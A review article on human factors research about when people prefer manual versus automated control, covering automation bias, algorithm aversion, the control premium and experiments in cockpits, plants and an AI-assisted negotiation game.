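# Do people prefer manual or automated control? The evidence from human-machine teams

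## What does it mean to prefer manual or automated control?

Many machines now run without continuous human control but still have a person in charge. Autopilots fly aircraft while pilots watch, computers hold temperatures and pressures steady in chemical plants, and software recommends diagnoses to doctors. The person can usually leave the task to the machine or take it over. Since the 1980s, researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people and equipment work together, have tried to find out which option people choose and whether they choose well. Their results seem to conflict. In some studies people keep doing tasks that a machine would do better, and in others they follow a machine that is wrong.

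Engineers call this kind of work supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) traces the term to an analogy with managing staff. A manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and summarize the results for the manager. In supervisory control, a computer takes the place of the staff.

In a chemical plant that makes resin in batches, the reactor temperature has to rise and fall along a set curve over several hours during each batch. A computer reads the thermometers and opens or closes the steam and cooling valves, while an operator supervises from the control room. Her work follows a cycle of five steps that Sheridan and Hennessy consider typical of all supervisory control. She plans the batch, instructs the computer by entering the curve, monitors the temperature while making small adjustments,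 intervenes if something goes wrong, and learns from the result how to plan better. If she turns the controller off and works the valves herself, she has switched to manual control. The term also covers decisions, such as when a doctor makes a diagnosis without the available software.

Real plants usually combine manual and automated control. In the nuclear power stations that Sheridan and Hennessy describe, electronics trigger the emergency cooling in an extreme abnormality, but operators must take the follow-up actions and handle less threatening failures entirely by themselves.

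### Levels of automation

The best-known scale for describing such mixtures has ten levels and comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of the remote control of underwater vehicles. At level 1 the resin operator gets no help. At the next three levels the computer advises her, displaying all the options at level 2, a short list at level 3 and a single recommendation at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if she approves, and at level 6 it does so unless she vetoes the action within a set time. At levels 7 to 9 the computer acts first, and the levels differ in how much it tells her afterwards. At level 10 it acts with no human involvement.

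Inferring a preference from an operator's behavior requires knowing the level of automation. Suppose the computer recommends more cooling and the operator does nothing. At level 4 the valve stays where it is, so she has in effect rejected the advice. At level 6 the valve opens, so doing nothing counts as accepting it.

A single number also can't describe a system that automates some functions more than others. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits the work into four functions, each of which can have its own level of automation: acquiring information, analyzing it, selecting an action and carrying the action out. The resin plant could collect and plot every temperature reading automatically and still leave all decisions about the valves to the operator. The model was meant to give designers a basis for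 deciding which functions to automate and how far, because automation changes what people do and does not merely replace them. An operator may welcome automation in one function and refuse it in another, so asking whether she "prefers automation" is too coarse unless the question specifies what the machine would do.

### Use, misuse and disuse

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from a 1997 review by Parasuraman and Riley. In their terms, *use* means that operators voluntarily switch automation on or off. *Misuse* is overreliance, as when the resin operator stops looking at the temperature and misses a stuck valve. *Disuse* is neglect or underuse, as when she runs a batch by hand that the controller would have run better. *Abuse* means that designers and managers automate a job without due regard for how this affects the performance of the people who do it.

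"Misuse" and "disuse" are judgments that require some knowledge of how well the person and the machine each perform, while "use" only describes what happened. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, mentions an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. That looks like disuse, but we can't tell from the anecdote alone, because the operators may have run the plant as well as the controller did. Bainbridge relates their behavior to the importance of skill, which lets a worker take over when necessary and is a large part of their standing among colleagues.

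Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse. Even an accurate alarm system will produce many false alarms when faults are rare. Suppose a system checks the reactor 100,000 times, and a dangerous fault is present in 100 of those checks. If the alarm sounds in 99% of the checks with a fault and 1% of those without one, it will sound 99 times for real faults and 999 times when there is no fault, so only about one alarm in eleven is real. An operator who learns to ignore the alarm will usually be right but will miss the real faults.

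Researchers have separate names for some narrower patterns. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) credits the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka with the term *automation bias*, which means using a machine's cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing." People with this bias go by the machine's output when they should be looking at the other information they have.

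Automation bias can produce two kinds of error, which Skitka defines in *Automation*, a report to NASA. An omission error happens when people fail to notice a problem because the machine did not detect it. The resin operator would make one if a cooling pump failed, no alarm sounded, and she overlooked the rising temperature on her gauge. A commission error happens when people follow an automated directive without verifying it, or despite signs that it is wrong. She would make one if the computer recommended more steam and she complied even though the gauge showed that the reactor was already too hot.

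The gauge is essential to both examples. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) points out that automation bias presupposes accessible evidence against the machine. If an operator's only thermometer is broken, following it is a mistake but not a bias. The paper calls automation bias weak when people never consult the contrary evidence, and strong when they know of it and follow the machine anyway. In one of the paper's real cases, from the 2003 Iraq War, American Patriot missile batteries fired on two friendly aircraft and three aircrew died. The operators had gone along with the system's automated threat classification even though they had noticed that some of its displays were incorrect.

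*Complacency* means monitoring an automated process too little because one assumes that it works. It overlaps with automation bias, especially with omission errors. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) review the experiments and conclude that attention plays a central part in both. Even people who aren't complacent miss some faults, because the job demands more vigilance than anyone has. Bainbridge notes that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens.

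*Algorithm aversion* is a newer term, close in meaning to disuse, for rejecting an algorithm's judgment although it is at least as accurate as the alternative. Jovchevski and colleagues describe it as the opposite of automation bias and note that studies have often found it after people saw the algorithm make a mistake.

### Four measures of preference

Studies that report a "preference" for manual or automated control may have measured different things. Some researchers ask people what they want. Others record which mode people switch on, or how often they accept a machine's recommendations. Still others measure how closely people monitor the machine while it works. The results of these measures often don't agree.

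The resin operator might tell an interviewer that she would much rather run the reactor by hand. But on an ordinary eight-hour shift she leaves the controller on for seven hours, because she has two other reactors to look after. She accepts the computer's recommended changes nine times out of ten, yet she checks the raw temperature readings every two minutes, far more often than her colleagues do. A researcher who only interviewed her would say that she prefers manual control. One who only saw the switch records would say that she prefers automation, and one who only tracked her eyes might conclude that she hardly relies on the controller.

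Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, offer one reason for such gaps. They treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behavior, and other factors affect whether one leads to the other. An operator may trust a controller and intend to use it, but lack the time to engage it or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. The opposite can also happen. Skitka's participants underestimated how reliable an automated aid was, yet on average they followed about four of its six wrong directives.

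Behavioral measures also need careful interpretation. If an operator accepts 90% of the computer's recommendations, this may only mean that she would usually have made the same choice herself. Her acceptance is evidence of reliance mainly when she would otherwise have chosen differently. Monitoring is even harder to measure, because an operator can look at a display without taking it in. Bainbridge mentions the classic method of making operators write down the readings, but observes that people can do this without noticing what the numbers are.

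### A benchmark for rational reliance

Calling a choice a bias requires knowing what the better choice would have been. Dzindolet and colleagues use a standard from decision theory, in which a rational person relies on the machine when, and only when, doing so maximizes gains or minimizes losses. Disuse is failing to rely on the machine when a rational person would, and misuse is relying on it when a rational person would not.

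In the simplest case, the stakes are the same whoever does the task, and neither option has other drawbacks. A person should then hand over the task if the machine is more likely to succeed. Suppose a good batch of resin is worth $1,000 more than a spoiled one. If an automatic controller gets 90% of batches right and the operator gets 80% right, she gives up an average of $100 per batch by keeping the task. If the controller got only 70% right, she would lose the same amount by handing it over. Higher stakes increase the loss from a wrong choice but don't change which choice is right.

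The relevant probabilities are those for the case at hand, which may differ from the long-run averages. A controller that succeeds 90% of the time may do much worse when a thermometer has drifted. An operator who sees the drift and takes over for that batch is not showing algorithm aversion, even though the controller has the better overall record. Operators rarely know exactly how likely they or the machine are to succeed, so their choices depend on how much they trust the machine and how confident they are in themselves. A choice can therefore be reasonable given the operator's beliefs and still be a mistake by the benchmark.

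Other costs change the rule. Let *p*<sub>m</sub> and *p*<sub>h</sub> be the probabilities that the machine and the human succeed, *S* the difference in value between success and failure, and *C*<sub>m</sub> and *C*<sub>h</sub> the costs of using the machine and of working by hand. Handing over is then better when

(*p*<sub>m</sub> − *p*<sub>h</sub>) × *S* > *C*<sub>m</sub> − *C*<sub>h</sub>.

The controller in the earlier example succeeds 90% of the time. If a small, unusual order comes in, programming a new curve for it might take $150 worth of the operator's time, while running it by hand might take $30 worth. The controller's net value would then be $900 − $150 = $750 and the operator's $800 − $30 = $770, so she should run the batch by hand, although the machine is more accurate. If the controller instead succeeded only 75% of the time but cost $10 to use, while manual control cost $90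 because it drew her away from the other two reactors, the controller would be worth $740 and manual control $710. She should then use the controller, although it is less accurate. An observer who compared only success rates would wrongly call the first choice disuse and the second misuse.

The operator can also check the controller. Suppose a check costs $50, catches eight out of ten controller errors in time to save the batch, and never leads her to overrule the controller when it is right. If the controller fails 10% of the time, each check saves 0.10 × 0.8 × $1,000 = $80 on average, so she should check. If it fails only 2% of the time, the saving drops to $16, which is less than the check costs. But if a failure could wreck the reactor at a cost of $50,000, the saving at that same 2% rate rises to $800, and she should check. How much monitoring is enough therefore depends on the machine's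 reliability and the damage a failure would do, and one missed fault does not prove that an operator was complacent.

These sums hold only if the supervisor can check the computer's decisions, and Bainbridge doubts that this is always possible. If a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, and takes more factors into account, nobody can verify in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The supervisor can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

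A calculation for one batch also leaves out effects on later batches. Bainbridge writes that manual skills deteriorate without practice, so an experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may have lost much of her skill by the time she has to take over. One remedy Bainbridge considers is a short period of hands-on control in every shift. Each period may cost the plant a little, and an observer who applied the benchmark batch by batch would count it as disuse, even though the practice could be worthwhile over a year.

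### Two opposite patterns

Even with these allowances, both failures occur. Lee and See contrast operators in paper mills, who rejected automated controllers and so undermined the potential benefits, with the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. When the ship's automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Neither a general liking for manual control nor a general tendency to defer to machines would account for both cases.

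The two cases involve different measures, since the mill workers turned a machine down while the ship's crew failed to monitor one. That probably explains some of the conflict, but the same disagreement appears when the only question is who does the task. Sheridan and Hennessy expected novices to distrust a new system, and thought that operators with too little trust would prefer to do the work themselves. They also cited a 1982 study with the opposite result, in which some relatively inexperienced operators handed a task to a computer algorithm even though readily available evidence showed that they could do it better and faster themselves.

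## Do people keep control even when giving it up would pay?

An operator who keeps a task that a machine would do better may have misjudged the machine or herself. Or she may know that she is losing money and think that staying in charge is worth it. She behaves the same way in both cases, so watching her work can't show which explanation is right. Economists have tried to separate the two in the laboratory by asking people for their beliefs as well as observing their choices. The *control premium* is their term for the expected gain that a person gives up to keep control of a decision.

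### Putting a price on control

In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) let participants bet on either themselves or a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. Given their stated beliefs about who was more likely to be right, participants would have maximized their expected earnings by betting on themselves in 56.4% of the decisions. They did so in 64.9%, and the average participant was willing to sacrifice 8% to 15% of the expected earnings from the bets to bet on themselves.

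A working paper by Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012), also titled *The Control Premium*, describes the method in detail. The study had 108 participants, most of them students at the University of Delaware. In the main version, 86 participants each previewed 20 logic and reasoning questions for 15 seconds per question. Each participant would later answer ten of the questions, and a partner would answer the other ten. After each preview, participants estimated the chance of a correct answer.

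The experimenters rewarded honest estimates. For some participants, the computer picked one question and drew a random probability. If the participant's estimate was higher than that probability, she won $20 if the question was answered correctly. If her estimate was no higher, she got a lottery ticket that paid $20 with the drawn probability. Exaggerating her own chances could therefore make her miss a lottery ticket with better odds.

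Participants learned only afterwards that they would also make ten bets. In each, a participant bet on either one of her own questions or one of her partner's, and won $20 if the answer was correct. She saw her two earlier estimates on the screen but not the questions. If she had given herself a 50% chance and her partner 55%, betting on herself would cost her 0.05 × $20 = $1 in expected earnings.

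Participants would have bet on themselves half of the time if their beliefs had been accurate and they had no interest in control. Based on their estimates alone, they would have done so in 56.3% of their choices, but they actually did so in 59.9%. Overconfidence therefore explained about two thirds of the excess over 50%, and the control premium was the remaining third.

These figures show a smaller gap than the published ones. In the working paper, the 64.9% figure comes from a separate group of 22 participants, who never estimated any probabilities and chose with the questions in front of them. The published gap seems to be between that group's choices and other people's beliefs. Owens and colleagues suspected that participants who saw their own estimates were reluctant to make such an obviously costly choice. That may be true, but the evidence that the two groups differed was weak (p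 = 0.07).

The economists put a price on control by finding how much better a partner's chances had to be before each participant switched from betting on themselves to betting on the partner. On average, the gap was 3.1 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on how one treats people who never clearly paid for control. With $20 at stake, that gap is worth $0.62 to $1.19 per bet, or 8% to 15% of the bet's expected value of about $8.

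However, only 26 of the 83 participants who had a chance to keep control at a cost ever did so. Fifteen people bet on their partner at least once even though they thought they were more likely to be right themselves. The premium mattered mainly in close calls. When the two estimates were within 10 points of each other, participants bet on themselves 65.8% of the time, compared with a predicted 53.8%. When the estimates were more than 20 points apart, nearly everyone took the better bet.

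Another possible explanation is that people dislike unclear odds and know less about a partner's abilities than about their own. The experimenters therefore gave some participants extra information, including the partner's score on a practice quiz and the share of earlier participants who had answered the question correctly. Among the best-informed participants, the effect was only 0.4 percentage points when all choices were pooled, but the average individual premium was higher than in the other groups. Owens and colleagues concluded that the desire for control is distinct from a dislike of ambiguity, but their data are inconclusive.

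### Delegating to an algorithm

In the quiz, giving up control meant relying on another student. In *The intrinsic value of choice*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017) replaced the other student with computer algorithms and the quiz with a task that required no skill. They analyzed data from 50 participants, who began with 120 rounds of choosing between two colored shapes. In half the rounds the right shape won £10, and in the other half it avoided a loss of £10. The outcomes were random, so everyone was right half the time.

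In another 120 rounds, participants could leave the choice to an "artificial advisor," which they knew was an algorithm. Each round had a new advisor, and the screen showed its success rate and fee. In a round with a possible gain, a participant's own guess was worth £5 on average. A free advisor with an 80% success rate was worth £8, so delegating was the better choice. An advisor with a 90% success rate and a £5 fee was worth less than the participant's own guess.

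The researchers set the success rates and fees so that delegating was the better choice in exactly half of the rounds, but participants delegated in only 29%. In the gain rounds, they kept 47% of the choices they should have handed over, but handed over only 5% of those they should have kept. This cost them an average of £0.71 per round, about a seventh of what a guess was worth. The results for losses were almost identical, which is evidence against the idea that people hand over unpleasant decisions to avoid regret.

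Some participants might have believed that they were good at picking shapes. When the researchers asked at the end, participants estimated their success rate at 56.7% on average, slightly above the true 50%. This overconfidence explains only a small part of their preference for control. In the gain rounds, an advisor had to be worth £8.15 before the average participant was as likely to delegate as not, which implies a control premium of £3.15. Adjusting for participants' beliefs about their own success reduced the premium to £2.50 for gains and from £4.18 to £3.53 for losses.

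About four fifths of the premium remained after the adjustment, compared with a third in the quiz experiment. The two shares aren't directly comparable, because one is a share of money and the other a share of choices. But the difference in tasks probably matters too. People can overrate their skill at a quiz, whereas participants in the shape task had just spent 120 rounds being right half the time.

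The calculation also assumes that participants believed the success rates on the screen. Those who had found no pattern in the shapes might well have doubted that an algorithm could pick the right one 90% of the time, and they couldn't check because they never saw the results of the delegation rounds. If many participants had such doubts, part of the measured premium reflected distrust of the stated rates rather than a preference for control.

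Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues argue that participants knew they were losing money, because their estimates of how well they delegated were accurate on average. This inference seems too strong, since a participant can know that she gets about a quarter of her decisions about whether to delegate wrong without knowing that most of her errors come from keeping control when she should have delegated.

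### Aversion to algorithms that err

The shape experiment had no human advisors, so it can't show whether participants objected to algorithms in particular. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, tested for this in five experiments with about 2,400 participants. In three of them, participants used application data to predict how successful real MBA students had been. In the other two, they predicted how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. Participants then chose whether a statistical model's forecasts or a person's would determine their bonus.

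Before making this choice, some participants saw how accurate the model's forecasts had been, some saw how accurate the human forecasts had been, and the rest saw both or neither. The model was more accurate in every experiment. Human errors were 15% to 29% larger in forecasts about students and almost twice as large in forecasts about airline passengers. In the first experiment, participants would have earned an average of $1.78 by betting on the model and $1.38 by betting on their own forecasts, so those who bet on themselves could expect to earn about 22% less.

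Seeing how the model performed made people less likely to choose it in all four experiments that tested this. Of the participants who saw both the model's and the human's forecasts, 83% had seen the model do better, yet this group was among the least likely to bet on it. Seeing the model's errors consistently lowered people's confidence in it, but seeing the human's larger errors lowered confidence in the human in only one experiment.

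A wish for control can't explain all of this. In the last experiment, participants chose between the model and another person, so they gave up control either way, yet seeing the model err still made them less likely to choose it. Control may have played some part, because people bet on the model more often when the alternative was another person than when it was themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues advise caution about this comparison because it is between separate experiments.

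If people object to errors that they can't correct, they should be more willing to use a model when they can adjust its forecasts. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested this with forecasts of high school students' percentile ranks on a math test. They told 288 participants that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

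A second experiment, with 816 participants, varied the size of the permitted adjustment:

| Permitted adjustment | Share choosing the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| Up to 2 percentiles | 68% |
| Up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| Up to 10 percentiles | 71% |

People seem to have wanted some control but not necessarily much of it. Those who could adjust the model's forecasts by 10 percentiles changed them by only 5 on average, and those who could adjust by 2 changed them by 1.3. Both groups also forecast more accurately than the group that couldn't make adjustments, because more of them used the model. Since a little control can satisfy people who would otherwise reject the better option, it is hard to put a fixed figure on how much accuracy people will give up for control. The preference isn't limited to machines, because in a supplementary experiment people also preferred another person's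 forecasts when they could modify them.

### Algorithm appreciation

Other experiments have found the opposite of aversion. Logg, Minson and Moore reported in 2019 that people gave more weight to an algorithm's advice than to other people's, a pattern known as *algorithm appreciation*. MIT's *How we really judge AI* presents this work and the 2015 paper on aversion as prominent examples of a long-running disagreement.

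The two findings conflict less than their names suggest. A person who takes advice still makes the decision. If she guesses 100, hears an algorithm's estimate of 200 and settles on 150, she has moved halfway toward the algorithm and can ignore it next time. In the 2015 experiments, by contrast, participants had to choose whether the model or a person would determine their whole bonus. Even then, most people who knew nothing about the model's performance chose the model, as Dietvorst and colleagues pointed out in a later paper.

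Recent meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, also find both patterns. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) covers 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It measures preferences in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. People favored AI by 0.27 when they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment. Otherwise they favored humans by 0.50. The preference for AI was stronger in studies that measured attitudes than in those that measured behavior, so people may be less willing to use AI than they say.

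*Not all AI is created equal* (2025) combines 440 results from 76,142 participants and finds a small average aversion of 0.21 among consumers. It argues that this resistance depends strongly on context, is changing rapidly and is often an artifact of research methods. We can't predict from this average what people will do with a particular machine. The average also doesn't measure a control premium, because a patient who would rather see a doctor than an AI is not asking to make the diagnosis herself.

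Newer evidence on delegation also suggests that perceived capability matters. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants could hand decisions about grammar, travel and images to an AI. They were more likely to delegate when they believed more strongly that the AI would be right. This belief mattered most for grammar, where people delegated less, and least for images, where they already delegated a lot.

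### An AI advisor, coach or delegate

Most of these experiments involve one person and one algorithm. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) studied negotiations, where one person's use of AI also affects others. Its 243 participants played bargaining games in groups of three. Players tried to gain by trading colored chips, which were worth different amounts to different players. On each of nine turns, one player proposed a trade, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two accepted or declined.

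Everyone played three games, each with a different form of help from the same language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The *Advisor* recommended a move, which the player could accept or change. The *Coach* commented on a move the player had already drafted. The *Delegate* made the move itself, and the player couldn't edit or veto it. Players chose on every turn whether to use the AI, and the other players couldn't see their choice.

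When asked which form of help they would want if they played again, 44% of players chose the Advisor, 19% the Delegate and 15% the Coach, while 21% wanted none. People who preferred the Advisor often cited its effectiveness, and some also mentioned keeping "full control." Actual use differed less than stated preference, with players using the Advisor for 55% of their proposals and the Delegate for 49%. Many people who would not have picked the Delegate therefore still used it when it was the only help available.

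The researchers measured each group's total gain, or surplus, as a share of the maximum possible. Groups without AI had reached 0.537 in an earlier experiment. Access to the Delegate raised this by 0.084, or about 16%, while the Advisor added 0.006 and the Coach 0.026. Only the Delegate's effect was statistically significant (p = 0.033), but not after correction for three comparisons (p = 0.10). The gain for individual players was smaller and not significant even before the correction.

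Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to what they call a human filter. The Delegate's proposals reached the other players unaltered, but players who asked the Advisor for a proposal edited 29% of its suggestions, more often shrinking the trade than enlarging it. The Coach had even less influence. After its feedback, players changed only 30.5% of their offers and kept 96% of their original decisions to accept or decline. Many players seem to have preferred cautious, equal swaps, which feel fair but forgo possible gains.

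The trades themselves suggest that edits were only part of the story:

| Form of help | Surplus per accepted trade, AI-assisted proposals | Surplus per accepted trade, manual proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor | 3.20 | 2.68 |
| Coach | 2.90 | 2.75 |
| Delegate | 3.29 | 3.11 |

AI-assisted trades were about as common with the Advisor as with the Delegate, and almost as valuable. The trades people proposed by hand differed more between the two. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the Delegate's bold offers improved bargaining for the whole group. They also acknowledge that skilled bargainers may have been more inclined to play by hand when the alternative was the Delegate, which would produce the same pattern.

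The preference for the Advisor also doesn't establish the size of a control premium. The instructions deliberately didn't mention that the AI was better at the game than people, and the researchers didn't ask participants what they expected to earn with each form of help. Someone who doubted the AI had good reason to want a veto. The AI also took more than ten seconds of each 60-second turn to respond, which left players less time to consider its advice and may have pushed them toward quick moves of their own.

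The results may not carry over to other tasks. The chips in these games had fixed values, so an edit that lowered the surplus was a loss. In an actual negotiation, the person may know something about her own goals that the AI doesn't, and she may have to answer for a bad deal. The players were also strangers, and their games ended after nine turns. Among colleagues who will bargain again, choosing an even swap instead of a more profitable deal may help build the trust that later deals depend on.

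## When do people follow automation that is wrong?

Players who edited the AI's bargaining proposals tended to lose by interfering with good advice. In 1992, Mosier and two colleagues found the opposite problem in a simulated engine fire, where pilots followed bad advice. An automated checklist wrongly advised some of the pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning. Jovchevski and colleagues report that 75% of these pilots complied, although cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. Only 25% of pilots with a traditional checklist shut down the wrong engine.

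Mosier and Skitka called this pattern automation bias in a 1996 book chapter. Researchers have proposed three main causes: people save mental effort by accepting a recommendation instead of comparing several instruments, they treat the computer as an authority with better judgment than their own, and they feel less responsible when they share the work with a machine. People also make less effort when they share work with other people. Skitka cites an experiment in which people working in groups of three made more than twice as many errors in spotting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone.

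If people follow wrong automation to save effort, they should mostly fail to look at the contrary evidence. If they defer to it as an authority, they should see that evidence and follow the machine anyway. If they don't feel responsible enough, making them feel more accountable should help.

### Errors with and without an aid

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who did the same simulated flight task with and without a computer's help. According to Skitka's report to NASA, 80 undergraduates each completed eight flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and four gauges. When their aircraft passed a marker on the map, they had to press the button that matched its color. When a gauge entered its red zone, they had ten seconds to press that gauge's button, or a reset button if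 three gauges went red together.

Half of the participants had a monitoring aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told them that the aid could miss events or give wrong directives, but that the map and gauges were always accurate. Out of 100 events, the aid announced 88 correctly, missed six and gave a wrong directive for another six. The table shows the average number of events that each group handled correctly:

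| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid announced correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid missed | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 with a wrong directive | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The 6.0 is not in the NASA report but follows from the group's other scores. People without the aid overlooked 3% of the events that the aid would have missed, while people with the aid overlooked 41%. Ordinary inattention therefore can't explain most of the omission errors. Commission errors were even more common. Only one participant with the aid made none, and 23% followed all six wrong directives.

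In the 1999 paper, participants with the aid gave about five more correct responses over the whole task than those without it. They gave about 11 more on ordinary events and about six fewer on the 12 events where the aid failed. According to the abstract, participants without the aid outperformed those with it, but that is true only of those 12 events.

A questionnaire offered some support for the second and third causes. Participants who believed that the aid made them more accurate committed more errors of both kinds (correlations of 0.44 for omissions and 0.59 for commissions). So did those who felt that it let them "off-load responsibility" (0.44 and 0.66). But participants answered the questionnaire after the task, so the relationship could run the other way, since someone who had followed the aid throughout might well have concluded afterward that they had given up responsibility to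 it.

### Second crew members and warnings

Many cockpits and control rooms have more than one person on duty, so a colleague might catch what the first person misses. In a second experiment for the NASA report, 48 students worked alone and another 96 worked in pairs. In each pair, the pilot did the tracking and pressed the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch for events but also had multiplication problems to solve.

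Participants averaged 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, out of a possible six of each. Having a second person made no significant difference to either. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also reported this result in a journal article. The multiplication problems may have kept some co-pilots from helping much, but crew members in real cockpits have other duties too.

The researchers also tried several ways of getting people to check. Adding the word "Verify" to every directive had no effect, and telling participants that they must verify directives didn't significantly reduce their errors. Participants who were taught about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them made fewer commission errors, averaging 2.59 compared with 3.84 after the normal instructions. They still made just as many omission errors as the others, perhaps because a directive reminds people to check, but nothing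 does when the automation misses an event.

Evidence is mixed on whether accountability makes people less likely to follow automation that is wrong. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots in a simulator and found that holding them accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful anyway, so the feeling of accountability may not have caused the difference.

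### Did they look at the evidence?

Skitka used written scenarios to test whether people who make commission errors overlook the contrary evidence or see it and side with the machine. The scenarios put all the evidence in front of the participants. In one, 70 students imagined hearing a bang and smelling smoke while flying a twin-engine plane. The computer reported that the first engine was on fire, but the gauges showed that the second was failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, which varied the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges.

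The students' average choice was 0.01 on a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer). When the reliabilities differed, most students followed the more reliable source. Skitka concluded that people in the flight task had probably failed to check the gauges, because students who had both readings in front of them showed no general preference for the computer. This inference is indirect, because Skitka did not measure where people in the flight task had looked, and choosing between two stated percentages is much easier than reading gauges while steering.

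Another scenario suggested a different reason for some commission errors. Sixty-one students imagined supervising a nuclear reactor. In one version, the computer indicated that they should shut it down while the gauges showed nothing wrong, and in the other version these roles were reversed. The students tended to follow whichever source indicated a shutdown, with an average of 0.36 toward the computer in the first version and 0.38 toward the gauges in the second. In the flight task, the aid's wrong directives usually directed participants to act when the gauges indicated no need to, so some participants may have obeyed because they preferred doing something to doing nothing, and not because the directive came from a computer.

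People sometimes have to work out alternatives before they can tell that a machine's advice is poor. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, studied 30 airline pilots who used an experimental computer system to plan route changes during a flight. The system usually helped people find routes that saved fuel. But like most such systems, it was "brittle," meaning that it could fail in situations its designers had not anticipated. When the computer suggested a poor plan, pilots explored fewer alternatives, and some made worse decisions as a result. A reminder to check the advice would be of limited use here, because pilots can't compare a plan with alternatives they never generated.

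### Following a wrong diagnosis

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, recorded which evidence people opened before they followed a machine. In the first of two experiments, 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. The system normally ran by itself, but when an alarm came on, the student had to work out which of nine faults had occurred and order the right repair. The repair took 60 seconds, during which a person or a machine had to keep the oxygen or cabin pressure steady. The students also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click an icon whenever it appeared.

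Most readings stayed hidden until the student clicked on them, which let the computer log every check. Each reading then remained visible for ten seconds. Students needed two to four readings to identify a fault or verify a diagnosis, and for the most complex faults they also had to try a control action and watch its effect.

The researchers divided the students into four groups of 14. One group worked without an aid. The second had an aid that diagnosed each fault, and the third had one that also listed recommended actions. The fourth had an aid that would carry out the whole procedure once the student approved it. The researchers told the students with an aid that it was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should check its diagnoses.

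Everyone worked by hand for the first 40 minutes. For the next two hours the three groups had their aids, which diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. In this period, the aids raised the share of correct diagnoses on the ordinary faults from between 81% and 86% to about 100%. The group without an aid averaged 91%. The most automated aid brought the largest improvements in speed and control:

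| Type of aid | Time to identify a fault | Time oxygen was out of range | Followed the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 28.3 s | 142.5 s | 6 of 14 |
| Diagnosis and recommended actions | 28.5 s | 137.6 s | 7 of 14 |
| Diagnosis and automatic execution | 20.9 s | 103.1 s | 5 of 14 |

In the last 40 minutes, everyone worked by hand again. The groups that had carried out the repairs themselves now controlled the oxygen better than at the start, but the group with automatic execution controlled it slightly worse.

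Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 followed its wrong diagnosis, while only one of the 14 without an aid misdiagnosed the same fault. The degree of automation made no significant difference to this error, but with 14 people per group the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Manzey and colleagues cite two earlier studies, one with pilots, in which wrong advice did more damage when the aid was more automated.

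According to the logs, few of the students had been obviously careless. Those with an aid had opened, on average, more than 90% of the readings needed to verify its earlier diagnoses. Of the 18 who followed the wrong diagnosis, only seven had skipped a necessary check. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong.

Students who caught the error spent more time on each reading than they had on earlier faults, presumably because something didn't fit, while those who missed it spent as long as usual. Manzey and colleagues suspected that these students had looked at the contradictory readings without taking them in.

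### Looking without seeing

A second experiment tested this suspicion on 88 engineering students, who all used the most automated aid. The simulation stopped as soon as a student accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and the student then had to report which readings they had opened and what those readings had shown.

Eleven students followed the wrong diagnosis, and six of them had not checked everything. Of the five who had, four could not correctly recall what they had seen. Three of them reported that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as it would have been if the aid were right, although the actual reading was much too low. Only one student followed the aid despite knowing about all the contradictory evidence, and he could not give a clear reason. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four had trouble recalling their checks.

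Four people are too few to show how common this failure is, but the pattern resembles what Mosier and colleagues had found among professional pilots. When the pilots described how they had reached their decisions, they tended to "remember" seeing expected cues that had not been there.

Failures of this kind also lie between the weak and strong automation bias that Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish. The four students had consulted the contrary evidence, so their bias wasn't weak, but they didn't know what it showed, so it wasn't strong either. This affects how harshly we judge them, because Jovchevski and colleagues regard weak bias as a sign of negligence, and these students had made every required check.

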